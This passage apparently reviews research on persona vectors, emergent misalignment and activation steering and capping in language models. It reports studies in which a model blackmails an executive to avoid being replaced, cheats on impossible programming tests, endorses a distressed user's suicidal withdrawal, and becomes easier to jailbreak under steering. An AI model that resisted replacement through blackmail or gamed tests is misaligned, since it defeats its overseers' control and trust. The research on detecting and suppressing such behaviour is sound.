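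Vetter and colleagues also brought Gemma 2's misalignment down to close to 1% in all three fields by subtracting a latent for megalomaniacal declarations. Adding back latents that fine-tuning had weakened worked about as well. In Llama, adding back a latent for claims about the assistant's role cut misalignment after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Gemma 2, adding back one for polite expressions of uncertainty cut it from 27.5% to 1.3%. Weakening the default Assistant persona may therefore contribute as much to misalignment as strengthening a harmful one. These are the best cases, though, and models trained on bad security advice were harder to correct.

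### What one villain can't explain

Vetter and colleagues found that the size of a latent's shift during fine-tuning didn't predict how much misalignment it induced. If fine-tuning simply turned up one bad character, the latents that shifted most should induce the most misalignment. A large shift is a reason to test a latent, but it doesn't show that the latent is responsible.

The latents that induced misalignment also did not reliably suppress it. Subtracting the strongest ones in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to correct the misaligned versions of those models across the three fields. Such a latent is sufficient but not necessary for harmful behaviour, so the fine-tuned model must be producing that behaviour in another way. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtraction works best when the latent matches whatever is driving the misalignment in that model. A direction that induces harmful behaviour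 when added may therefore do nothing when subtracted from a model that is already misaligned.

The behaviour of the GPT-4o models also varied more than a single character would allow. Wang and colleagues scored each model on several kinds of bad behaviour, and scored the original GPT-4o in the same way while steering it with each important latent. No misaligned model's scores matched those produced by any one latent. The toxic persona latent, for instance, made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often without making it less accurate, while a latent for sarcasm and satire reduced its accuracy. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, and a latent for sarcasm in fiction was also more active in them.

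Several characters could contribute to the unwanted behaviour at once. Seven of the ten strongest latents in GPT-4o relate to toxicity, sarcasm or mockery, and the other three to fiction or first-person narrative. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes the ordinary Assistant as built from fragments of many speakers, and a misaligned Assistant may be built the same way. The persona account can allow for this, but its predictions become less precise, because almost any mixture of bad behaviour could come from some mixture of characters.

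The hardest result to explain involves web texts that activate the harmful latents. Vetter and colleagues searched a million documents for those that most strongly activated 23 of these latents. They didn't have the four models' training data, so they used a public collection of similar text. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. If pre-training on such texts had formed the bad characters, we might expect fine-tuning on them to bring those characters out.

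Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 documents for each latent made the latent more active in 21 of 23 cases but didn't produce coherent misalignment. The researchers then took the documents for three of the latents, gave each document a matching question and cleaned up the text while keeping its content and tone. The highest misalignment rate from training on these pairs was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini used the same documents only as inspiration for new question-and-answer pairs, misalignment reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs based on documents for one model's latent also produced misalignment in another model.

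The villainous content had some effect, since synthetic pairs based on random documents gave a lower rate, 4.0%, in Gemma 3 at the same training settings. But the content wasn't enough on its own, and Vetter and colleagues can't yet tell whether the question-and-answer format or the way language models write was also needed.

One possible explanation is that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the Assistant's role instead of creating a new one. This fits the result fairly well, because a web page about a villain gives little information about the Assistant, while a harmful reply to a user's question shows the Assistant itself behaving badly. A simpler possibility is that the web pages disrupted the models' ability to hold a conversation before any persona could show up. An experiment with harmful answers written by people, in ordinary chat format, would help decide between these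 explanations.

### Do separate models go wrong in the same way?

If misaligned models draw on a character from pre-training, models fine-tuned on different bad data should end up with similar internal changes. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Soligo and colleagues (2025) found this similarity when they extracted misalignment directions from models trained on different datasets. The cosine similarities between the directions were mostly above 0.8, which is high for spaces with so many dimensions.

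Nadaf points out that the models were all versions of one released model, fine-tuned through small sets of added weights. The convergence therefore shows that different datasets change this model in similar ways, but not that different base models share a misaligned persona. Soligo and colleagues hypothesised that the direction was already present in the original model, based on how well it transferred between models, but they never measured this. They also cautioned that steering successfully with one direction doesn't rule out a more complex representation.

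The similarity also depends on the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found high cosines among models trained on advice or general chat, but low and sometimes negative cosines between those models and models trained on code. When Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct was trained on bad medical advice, deleting its own misalignment direction reduced its misalignment, but deleting the direction taken from a version trained on insecure code made its misalignment significantly worse.

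So a developer can't assume that a direction from one misaligned model will fix another, even when both started from the same weights. Wang and colleagues had seen similar differences between misaligned versions of GPT-4o. Their insecure-code models behaved most distinctively and were more likely to talk about control or violating privacy, while the bad-advice models more often gave users harmful advice. Yet the toxic persona latent was active in both groups. Misaligned models may share some components but differ in the direction of their overall change.

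*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looks for shared components among attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. The researchers copied a head's output from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the activation along the misalignment direction. They found heads at three locations that the fine-tuned models had in common. Activations at these locations could partly replace one another across models, but the researchers tested this on fixed responses, not on new ones that the models wrote.

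Behaviour shows a similar mix of general and specific effects. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) separates the subject of a conversation from the task the model is doing, such as tutoring or giving a critique. Misalignment carried over easily between subjects but much less between tasks. For example, when tutoring on any subject, a model trained on misaligned tutoring misbehaved more often than one trained on misaligned critiques. This pattern would fit a persona whose behaviour varies with the situation, or a habit the model has learned for a particular kind of work, but not a character that is equally malicious everywhere.

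### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied this spread in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* without first settling what causes it. They use "persona" to mean a consistent pattern of behaviour, such as giving unsafe advice, and make no claim about internal features. They fine-tuned five models on bad advice in one subject and measured how often the models gave bad advice in that subject and in others.

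The two rates followed a simple rule. Let p₁ be the rate of unsafe answers in the training subject and p₂ the rate in another subject. Then:

Φ⁻¹(p₂) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p₁)

The probit function Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The slope β describes how quickly the behaviour in the other subject rises with the behaviour in the training subject. For example, if α is −1 and β is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical answers 50% of the time will give unsafe answers in the other subject about 16% of the time. If the medical rate is 84%, the other rate is about 31%, and if the medical rate is 98%, the other rate is about 50%.

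For each pair of subjects, one line fitted all five models fairly well, including Falcon Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The lines explained at least 90% of the variance (an R² of 0.9) in all 14 main comparisons. Predicting a model that hadn't been used to fit the line was harder, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. The rule is therefore only a rough guide to unsafe advice, which worries developers more.

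Changing the learning rate or training for longer mostly moved models along the same line, so a developer could reduce the spread this way only by having the model learn less of what the data taught. Training only a few late layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice. Between medical and do-it-yourself advice, for example, the slope was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. But sycophancy appeared in new subjects at almost the same rate as in the training subject, whichever layers they trained.

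A shared persona could produce such regular lines, but so could other mechanisms that strengthen behaviour in several subjects at once. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at different layers, using directions that separated unsafe from safe medical answers. Steering produced the most unsafe advice at the middle layers and had little effect at early or late ones. The slopes from steering were noisy and showed no consistent trend with depth, whereas those from fine-tuning fell almost steadily from early to late layers. So researchers can't infer where training will make a behaviour spread from the layer where a direction most easily brings it out. If fine-tuning and steering both worked through one persona direction, their results should match more closely, although some mismatch isn't surprising because changing weights is different from adding a vector.

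### Explanations without a villain

Minegishi and colleagues (2026) explain emergent misalignment by the geometry of a model's features. According to Vetter and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning data tend to cause misalignment when the latents they activate lie close to toxic ones. The explanation relies on superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles.

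Suppose, for example, that a model represents insecure code with the direction (1, 0) and toxicity with (0.6, 0.8). If fine-tuning moves activations by 5 units along the insecure-code direction, the change is (5, 0), and its projection on the toxicity direction is 5 × 0.6 = 3. The model has moved towards toxicity even though no training example was toxic and no character was involved.

The geometric account and the persona account are hard to tell apart, since two directions may lie close together because the same kinds of people write both kinds of text. Wang and colleagues found that their ten misalignment latents were more similar to each other than random latents were, which either account would predict. The accounts do suggest different ways to check training data: a developer who accepts the geometric account would filter out examples whose latents lie near toxic ones, while one who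 accepts the persona account would ask what each example implies about the person answering. The web documents about villains are hard to explain on the geometric account, because they activated the harmful latents themselves, not just nearby ones, and did not produce coherent misalignment.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be, or whether it will account for all of the model's behaviour. This matters for steering because one vector would remove a single consistent persona more easily than a collection of loosely related unwanted behaviours.

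Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strictest version of their view, in which fine-tuning only changes the odds on different characters, somewhat too strong for the evidence. One of their experiments gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin flip that would decide between a probability exercise and a request to help poison a city's water supply. The model completed the message with the result that led to the exercise 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many variants of this test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes roughly equal odds. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing, so post-training seems to have changed more than how the model plays one character.

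*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises another possibility, that harmful fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to keep characters apart. The damaged model could give harmful answers without adopting a villainous persona, and a persona vector might correct little of the damage. To test this, the paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to preserve its characters' original answers to a questionnaire. If the Assistant still became harmful while the other characters remained distinct, a shift in the Assistant alone could cause emergent misalignment.

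## Does steering away from a trait while the model is running suppress the behaviour?

Whatever gives a model an unwanted trait, the most direct way to use a persona vector against it is to subtract the vector while the model writes. This requires no retraining, and a developer can switch it off at any time. Written out in full, the rule specifies a layer ℓ and a token t:

h(ℓ, t) ← h(ℓ, t) − c · v(ℓ)

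The developer has to choose the layer, the tokens and the coefficient c, and researchers mostly do so by trial and error. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) add vectors for writing styles at layer 16 or 20. They try whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5, then search in steps of 0.1 around the best one. Among the settings with an average coherence score of at least 75, they keep the one that expresses the trait most strongly. A developer who wanted to suppress a trait would instead keep the one that expresses it least.

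Which tokens are steered determines whether steering affects how the model processes the prompt or only how it writes the reply. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, steer only at the latest token, so steering affects each word of the reply as the model writes it and, at most, the last token of the prompt.

No single coefficient suits every reply. With the toy sycophancy direction (0.6, 0.8) used earlier, a flattering reply at (2, 1) has a projection of 2.0, and a frank one at (1, −0.5) has a projection of 0.2. Steering away with a coefficient of 2 moves the flattering reply to (0.8, −0.6), where its projection is zero, but it moves the frank reply to (−0.2, −2.1), where its projection is −1.8. The frank reply needed almost no correction, and this much might make it rude.

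Other traits can change too. If warmth lies along (0, 1), which is close to the sycophancy direction, the same subtraction lowers both replies' projections on warmth by 1.6.

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) therefore separates efficacy (whether steering changes the intended property) from specificity (whether it leaves everything else alone). In the toy example, subtraction is effective on the flattering reply but not specific.

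### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

Some of the clearest evidence that steering away from a direction can suppress serious misbehaviour comes from Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed components that also varied in emotionally neutral text. The resulting directions are active for any character's emotions, including the user's, so they represent passing states rather than lasting traits of the Assistant. But the researchers built and steered with them in much the same way as persona vectors.

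In one test, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. The researchers then steered the model by adding or subtracting vectors 5% as long as a typical activation. Subtracting the "desperate" vector cut the blackmail rate to 0%, and adding it raised the rate to 72%. Adding the "calm" vector also cut the rate to 0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66%.

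These figures come from an early version of the model, because the final version recognised the test too readily to blackmail anyone. In the paper, 22% is the rate for this one scenario, but *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Anthropic's shorter article about the research, gives it as the rate across a suite of similar scenarios.

Steering the "desperate" direction had a similar effect on cheating. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5% of the time with "desperate" lowered by 0.1 and about 70% of the time with it raised by 0.1. That gap combines the effects of lowering and raising the direction. One task, which required summing a list of numbers impossibly fast, gives a better idea of the effect of lowering it alone. The model cheated on that task 30% of the time without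 steering and never with "desperate" lowered by 0.05.

So efficacy was high, at least in these tests, but specificity was poorer across the other emotions. Lowering "nervous" made blackmail more common, and the model then expressed few moral doubts about it. Lowering "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model less sycophantic but harsher. For example, when a user believed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely disagreed. With "loving" lowered, it disagreed more bluntly. With "calm" lowered, it swore at the user and said the user was having a mental breakdown.

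These side effects can put a developer's aims in conflict. Adding "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating, but it also increased sycophancy.

The model's behaviour can also get worse without raising the blackmail rate. When the researchers lowered "calm" by 0.1, the model often emailed the whole company about the affair, which didn't count as blackmail because the model made no threat.

### Less sycophancy without more candour

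Subtraction achieved much less in Kumar and colleagues' study of personal advice. They had Olmo-3-7B-Instruct reply to online posts asking for advice, mostly from Reddit. A judge model read only the posts and picked out 642 that called for challenging the writer and 605 that did not. The researchers then measured how often Olmo's replies centred on a challenge without showing contempt.

Without steering, the model pushed back in 16% of the cases that warranted it. Subtracting the sycophancy vector raised this to 18% at a strength of 2 and 20% at a strength of 4. Adding a direction built from the difference between replies with constructive pushback and replies with none raised it to 23%, 28% and 39% at strengths of 1, 2 and 3.

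A reply can avoid flattery without challenging anyone. Kumar and colleagues rate advice on how comforting it is and on how well it supports a realistic view of the situation and the person's own choices. Making a reply less agreeable changes only how comforting it is, so the result may be contempt instead of useful criticism. They also found that a reply's projection on the sycophancy vector barely predicted whether it contained constructive pushback, scoring 0.57 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

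The pushback direction was fairly specific. Unwarranted pushback rose from 1% to 5%, and the average rating for tone, understanding and truthfulness rose slightly, from 4.40 to 4.54 out of 7. The researchers also tried steering only when a simple classifier predicted from the model's activations that a challenge was warranted. On half of the posts, this selective steering produced less unwarranted pushback than steering every reply (3% rather than 7%), but also less warranted pushback (31% rather than 38%).

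Kumar and colleagues call these experiments exploratory. They built the pushback direction partly from the replies of models already trained to give better advice, so they might not have been able to find it using the original model alone. They also didn't match the strengths of the two directions, and they tested on some of the posts they had used to build the pushback direction. That overlap probably matters little, since the 38% comes from posts they hadn't used to build it.

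Other vectors may do better against sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that ready-made persona vectors can rival a direction built specifically to reduce sycophancy, but the paper didn't compare them with the kind of sycophancy vector that Chen and colleagues introduced.

### When ratings and choices disagree

A trait expression score measures how a response reads, which may differ from what the model decides to do. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) measured both by having Qwen2.5-7B play economic games and explain its moves. They used the contrast method to build an altruism vector from 50 moral dilemmas, then steered with it at layer 20 of 28.

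In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much of it to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when Sun and Zhang added the vector with a coefficient of 3. Subtracting the vector made the model only slightly more selfish down to a coefficient of −2, and beyond that it became more generous again. The same reversal occurred in the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The reversal was less clear in the judge's altruism ratings.

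A model that gives away only $15 has little room to become more selfish, which may explain why subtraction had a small effect, but not why the offers rose. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may have its own direction rather than being the opposite of altruism. Damage from strong steering could also contribute, since at large coefficients the model's stated reasoning sometimes didn't match its final choice.

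Adding a vector for forgiveness raised the forgiveness rating in every game, but in several games the model's choices became less forgiving. When deciding how much money to entrust to a player who had betrayed it before, the steered model tended to send only about $30 and describe this as a careful step towards rebuilding confidence. The judge rated such answers as highly forgiving.

The same problem could make subtraction look more effective than it is. For example, a model might stop sounding sycophantic and still approve a bad plan. The study tested only one small model, and GPT-4.1-mini both rated its responses and extracted the choices from them. But extracting a dollar amount leaves less room for error than rating a character trait, so the choices are probably the more reliable measure.

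### Steering several traits at once

Developers usually want to suppress more than one trait. Subbiah and colleagues tested combinations of steering vectors for 36 writing styles, such as formal tone and rhyme, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This is indirect evidence about suppression, because they added the vectors instead of subtracting them, and styles may behave differently from character traits.

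Using two vectors together lowered the average trait expression score by 16 to 40 points out of 100 compared with using each alone. Coherence fell to between 37 and 65 when the researchers kept the coefficients they had tuned for each style separately, but stayed between 76 and 97 when they scaled the vectors to equal length and averaged them.

This trade-off is partly arithmetic. If four vectors of equal length are at right angles, their sum is twice as long as any one of them and so more likely to disrupt the text. Their average is half as long as a single vector, but it applies each trait at only a quarter of its original strength. In the tests with up to four styles, averaging kept the text coherent, but trait expression fell under every method, and with four styles most methods expressed the styles weakly or not at all. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the coefficient as the number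 of vectors grows, which would mean tuning it again for each combination.

Even a single vector may need retuning when the task changes. Many of the styles that worked on short general questions became much weaker when the model had to summarise a document or write an email. A developer who tunes a vector on test questions therefore can't assume the same coefficient will work in a finished product.

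### Side effects that standard tests miss

Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three kinds, each with its own test:

- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities, such as mathematics.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays the same. Steering a model to answer more harmless questions, for example, shouldn't stop it from refusing harmful ones.
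- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also survives unusual or hostile conditions, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, only two included a test of control specificity, and none included a test of robust specificity.

Goyal and Daumé applied all three tests to steering against over-refusal, the habit of refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In one of their five methods, they applied the contrast method to examples of the desired behaviour and of unwanted refusals. They included refusals of harmful requests among the desired examples so that the model would keep refusing such requests. They then added the resulting direction to the activations, which is the same as subtracting its opposite. The table shows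 each score before and after steering with this method. The safety scores come from a model that detects harmful content, and 1 is the safest.

| Model | Compliance with harmless requests | Safety on harmful requests | Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
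| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Steering worked, and safety on plain harmful requests changed little except in Llama 3.2 3B. Steering also mostly preserved scores for general knowledge and mathematics. But it made all four models easier to jailbreak, as did the other four methods to varying degrees.

The activations suggest that this happens because a jailbreak makes a harmful request resemble harmless ones in its activation as well as its wording. A direction that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests then also makes it more willing to answer the disguised one. Steering meant for another purpose can therefore weaken refusals unintentionally. Tang and colleagues found that steering during training can also change refusals.

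The study covers only one kind of steering, in models with up to 8 billion weights. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of several kinds, found a similar pattern in three small models. The side effects were largest on social behaviour and moral judgments, while reasoning scores changed by less than 2%. A developer who checks only knowledge and reasoning after steering will therefore miss the changes that matter most for an assistant's character.

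### Is the direction a cause, and does little else change?

Subtraction relies on the third assumption, that the direction causes the behaviour. Results for the "desperate" direction support this assumption well, because steering away from it reduced blackmail and steering towards it increased blackmail. General damage to the model could explain the decrease, but it would not explain well why steering the other way had the opposite effect.

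Other directions fail the same test. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that Tan and colleagues found some concepts to be "anti-steerable", meaning that steering towards them has the reverse effect. Kumar and colleagues saw a similar reversal in a model trained to imitate human advice. When they steered it with the difference between constructive and cynical challenges, constructive replies fell from 13% to 10% and cynical ones rose from 33% to 37%. Developers therefore have to test subtraction directly, as they do with Vetter and colleagues' latents, which could induce misalignment but not reliably suppress it.

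Even a successful test may not show that the effect is specific to the chosen direction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared directions of equal length, using task directions rather than trait directions. In a Llama model, the intended direction had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, and none of the four alternatives exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended direction scored 0.54, but three alternatives scored between 0.61 and 0.67. A random direction scored only 0.18, so a comparison with random directions alone would have made the intended direction's effect look far more specific than it was.

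The fifth assumption, that steering changes little else, holds much better for general abilities than for behaviour close to the target. Sycophancy shares directions with warmth, and over-refusal shares them with justified refusal, so a push strong enough to change one is likely to change the other. Activation capping avoids some of this harm because it doesn't push every reply, but in the toy example it would still make the flattering reply less warm.

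## Can limiting activations keep a model in its Assistant persona?

Activation capping changes a model's activations only when the model has moved too far from its default Assistant persona. Lu and colleagues developed it after finding that models often move away in ordinary conversation, without anyone trying to manipulate them, which the researchers call persona drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses the term for almost the opposite problem, where a model given a role gradually stops playing it.

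### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues simulated conversations on four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems that someone might take to a therapist, and the philosophy of AI. For each subject they wrote five imaginary users, and the language model Kimi K2 suggested 20 topics per user. One user was a graduate student who struggles with perfectionism and writes late at night, when their therapist isn't available. A language model played the user for up to 15 turns, giving 100 conversations per subject. The researchers repeated this with three models as the user (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5), in case one model's quirks affected the results.

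They averaged the activations over each reply and projected the result onto the Assistant Axis. The models mostly stayed within the Assistant's usual range in coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. The pattern was the same in Gemma, Qwen and Llama, whichever model played the user. Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, probably because the users asked for particular creative voices.

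But fifteen turns is short for coding work. *ContextEcho* (2026) used recorded coding sessions, one 1,242 turns long, and asked models test questions at 12 points along the way. Across 23 models, average drift ranged from slightly below zero to 0.83 points on a judge's scale from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully Assistant). The study measured how the models wrote, not their activations, but it suggests that coding doesn't reliably keep a model in persona over a long session.

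To find out what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The latest message's embedding alone predicted much of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but very little of the change in position from the previous reply (R² of 0.10).

They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the user's latest message, not on its previous position. If so, the projection falls during a conversation because the user's messages become more personal or more probing, not because earlier drift causes further drift. But the regression didn't include the model's previous position, so it doesn't test this directly. The latest message would also predict the change between two replies poorly whether or not the conclusion is right, because that change depends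 on the previous message too.

One of the longer conversations is more convincing. A user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps people trade on inside information, and the projection dropped at once. Questions about the broker's background lowered it further, but requests for practical explanations raised it until Qwen was back in the Assistant's range. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but when the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs.

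### Is a model more harmful when it is further from the Assistant?

Lu and colleagues tested this by giving a model a role and an unrelated question, then following its answer with a harmful request. They paired each of 275 roles with ten questions and tried 440 harmful requests after each of the 2,750 combinations.

The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied with the harmful requests. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so distance alone doesn't measure harmfulness.

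These characters also came from explicit instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model becomes harmful when it drifts during a conversation about someone's feelings.

### From constant steering to capping

Lu and colleagues first tried constant steering, which adds a multiple of the Assistant Axis to the activations at a middle layer for every token. The models took on other personas more readily when steered away from the Assistant. For example, Qwen was asked where it came from while playing an economist. It named the Alibaba lab that developed it when unsteered, but claimed to have been born in São Paulo when steered. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in mystical, poetic prose.

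Steering towards the Assistant greatly reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks, which tell the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Without steering, these jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a jailbreak. The steered models usually still engaged with the question but redirected it. For instance, when a jailbreak told Llama to play a violent eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment, the steered model suggested organising boycotts.

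The axis therefore has a causal effect on behaviour. But Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, warns that constant steering could harm a model's capabilities. Capping is intended to avoid this by acting only when the projection is too low:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Suppose the Assistant Axis is v = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, and the threshold τ is 3. At one token, the activation is h = (2, −1), so its projection is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0. This is 2 below the threshold, so the rule adds 2v. The new activation is (3.6, 0.2), whose projection is 3.

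At another token, h = (4, 3) and the projection is 5.0. Since 5 − 3 is positive, the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change. Constant steering with a coefficient of 2 would have had the same effect on the first token, but would also have pushed the second to a projection of 7. The table adds a third token that starts just below the threshold.

| Projection before | After capping at 3 | After constant steering by 2 |
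|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2.9 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) specifies that v must have length 1. The correction raises the dot product with v by the shortfall times the squared length of v, so a vector of length 2 would raise it by four times the shortfall.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) adapts the method to stop models from exploiting flaws in how their work is graded. It calls a minimum like this one a "floor" and uses "cap" only for a maximum.

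### Choosing the threshold and the layers

To set the threshold, Lu and colleagues collected projections from 912,000 responses, some from the default Assistant and the rest from the model acting out roles and traits. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best trade-off between reducing harm and preserving capabilities. They describe the 1st percentile as stricter than the 25th, so they seem to count percentiles from the Assistant end.

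The 25th-percentile threshold is also close to the average projection of ordinary Assistant replies, so many of those replies probably fall a little below it, and capping slightly changes them too. A stricter threshold would have a stronger effect but change more replies, a trade-off that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* also describes.

Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so the researchers tried ranges of neighbouring layers at different depths. They applied the cap at every token, using each layer's own axis. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

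With these settings, harmful responses to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's article about the research gives a figure of roughly 50%. Even with a 60% reduction, many attacks would still succeed. For example, a jailbreak that worked 80% of the time would still work 32% of the time.

The researchers used four benchmarks to check whether capping reduced the model's capabilities: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU Pro for general knowledge, GSM8k for mathematics and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken "soft skills". Overall performance didn't fall, and some settings slightly raised some scores.

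### A user who withdraws from other people

The case studies show how capping changes a whole conversation. In one, a simulated user in emotional distress grew attached to Llama. Llama at first cautiously described itself as a source of help and information, but later told the user that it had never interacted with anyone like them. Its projection on the Assistant Axis slowly fell. The user eventually stopped wanting to talk to anyone else and spoke of leaving the world behind. Llama endorsed this instead of treating it as a mental health emergency.

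Lu and colleagues then replayed the same user messages with capping. Llama still engaged with the user, but it gently suggested contact with other people and treated the suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. The researchers claim only that the original reply was clearly inappropriate, not that the replies with capping were the best possible.

Replaying the messages makes the two versions easy to compare, but the conversation becomes less realistic. By the later turns, the user is responding to things the capped model never wrote. A real user might have calmed down after the first suggestion to talk to a friend, or switched to a more agreeable chatbot. *Assistant Axis* (Lu, 2026) comes with a public demo where people can chat with the default and capped versions of Llama side by side.

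### How strong is the evidence for capping?

The reported results may be slightly too favourable, because Lu and colleagues chose the best setting using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks on which they report it. They also checked that setting on the case studies, but these are only a handful of conversations. With 1,100 jailbreaks, chance would typically shift the measured rate by only one or two percentage points, so it can't explain such a large fall in harm. Chance could more easily hide a small loss of capability, especially on EQ-Bench, which has only 171 problems.

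The test also favours the method because every jailbreak in it works by changing the model's persona, which is what the axis measures. An attacker who split a harmful request into innocent-looking technical questions might get answers from a model that never left its Assistant persona, and capping would then have no effect.

The researchers tested activation capping only on Qwen and Llama. Capping along the first principal component of persona space, which is similar to the Assistant Axis, reduced harmful answers less than capping along the axis itself. The method therefore depends on finding a good direction, and a similar one may not be enough.

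There is independent support for the idea of correcting only the activations that need it. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, told Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion. Constant steering lowered scores on all three of their capability benchmarks. The method that preserved capabilities best changes an activation only if its projection p is below a threshold m:

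h ← h + 2α(m − p) · v

With α = ½, this rule is the same as activation capping. Herbster and colleagues instead describe α = 1 as a full reflection, which puts the activation as far above the threshold as it was below. Their result therefore supports the general approach more than the exact rule. They also used directions for honesty and compassion, not the Assistant Axis.

They also found that thresholds can fail. Another of their methods moves every activation below the threshold to a fixed target in the honest range, so even an activation just below it may move a long way. With honesty steering, this reduced Llama's capabilities, because the activations for neutral text, such as benchmark questions, fell around or below the threshold and were steered even though the text wasn't dishonest.

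### A threshold set in English

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) found a similar problem with activation capping. They rebuilt the Assistant Axis for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, using 30 of the original roles and 50 of the questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, so this part of the original work replicates well. The other languages' axes had similarities with the English axis ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate extractions of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.886, so random variation is unlikely to explain how much it differs from the English one.

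They then projected each language's default Assistant activations onto the English axis at the layers that Lu and colleagues had capped. Only English was above the English threshold. Of the other 30 languages, those with the least text on the web were generally furthest below it. In these 30 languages, capping would change typical replies as well as unusual ones, which removes much of its advantage over constant steering.

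This wouldn't necessarily cause harm and might even help, but Yoo and colleagues didn't test a capped model. When they steered towards the Assistant in nine languages, harmful answers to a persona-based jailbreak fell from 51% to 23%, and at high strengths the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. So the English direction may be usable in other languages even though the English threshold isn't. A language model translated all the prompts and nobody checked the translations, which weakens the study.

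### What capping may cost in fiction and emotional support

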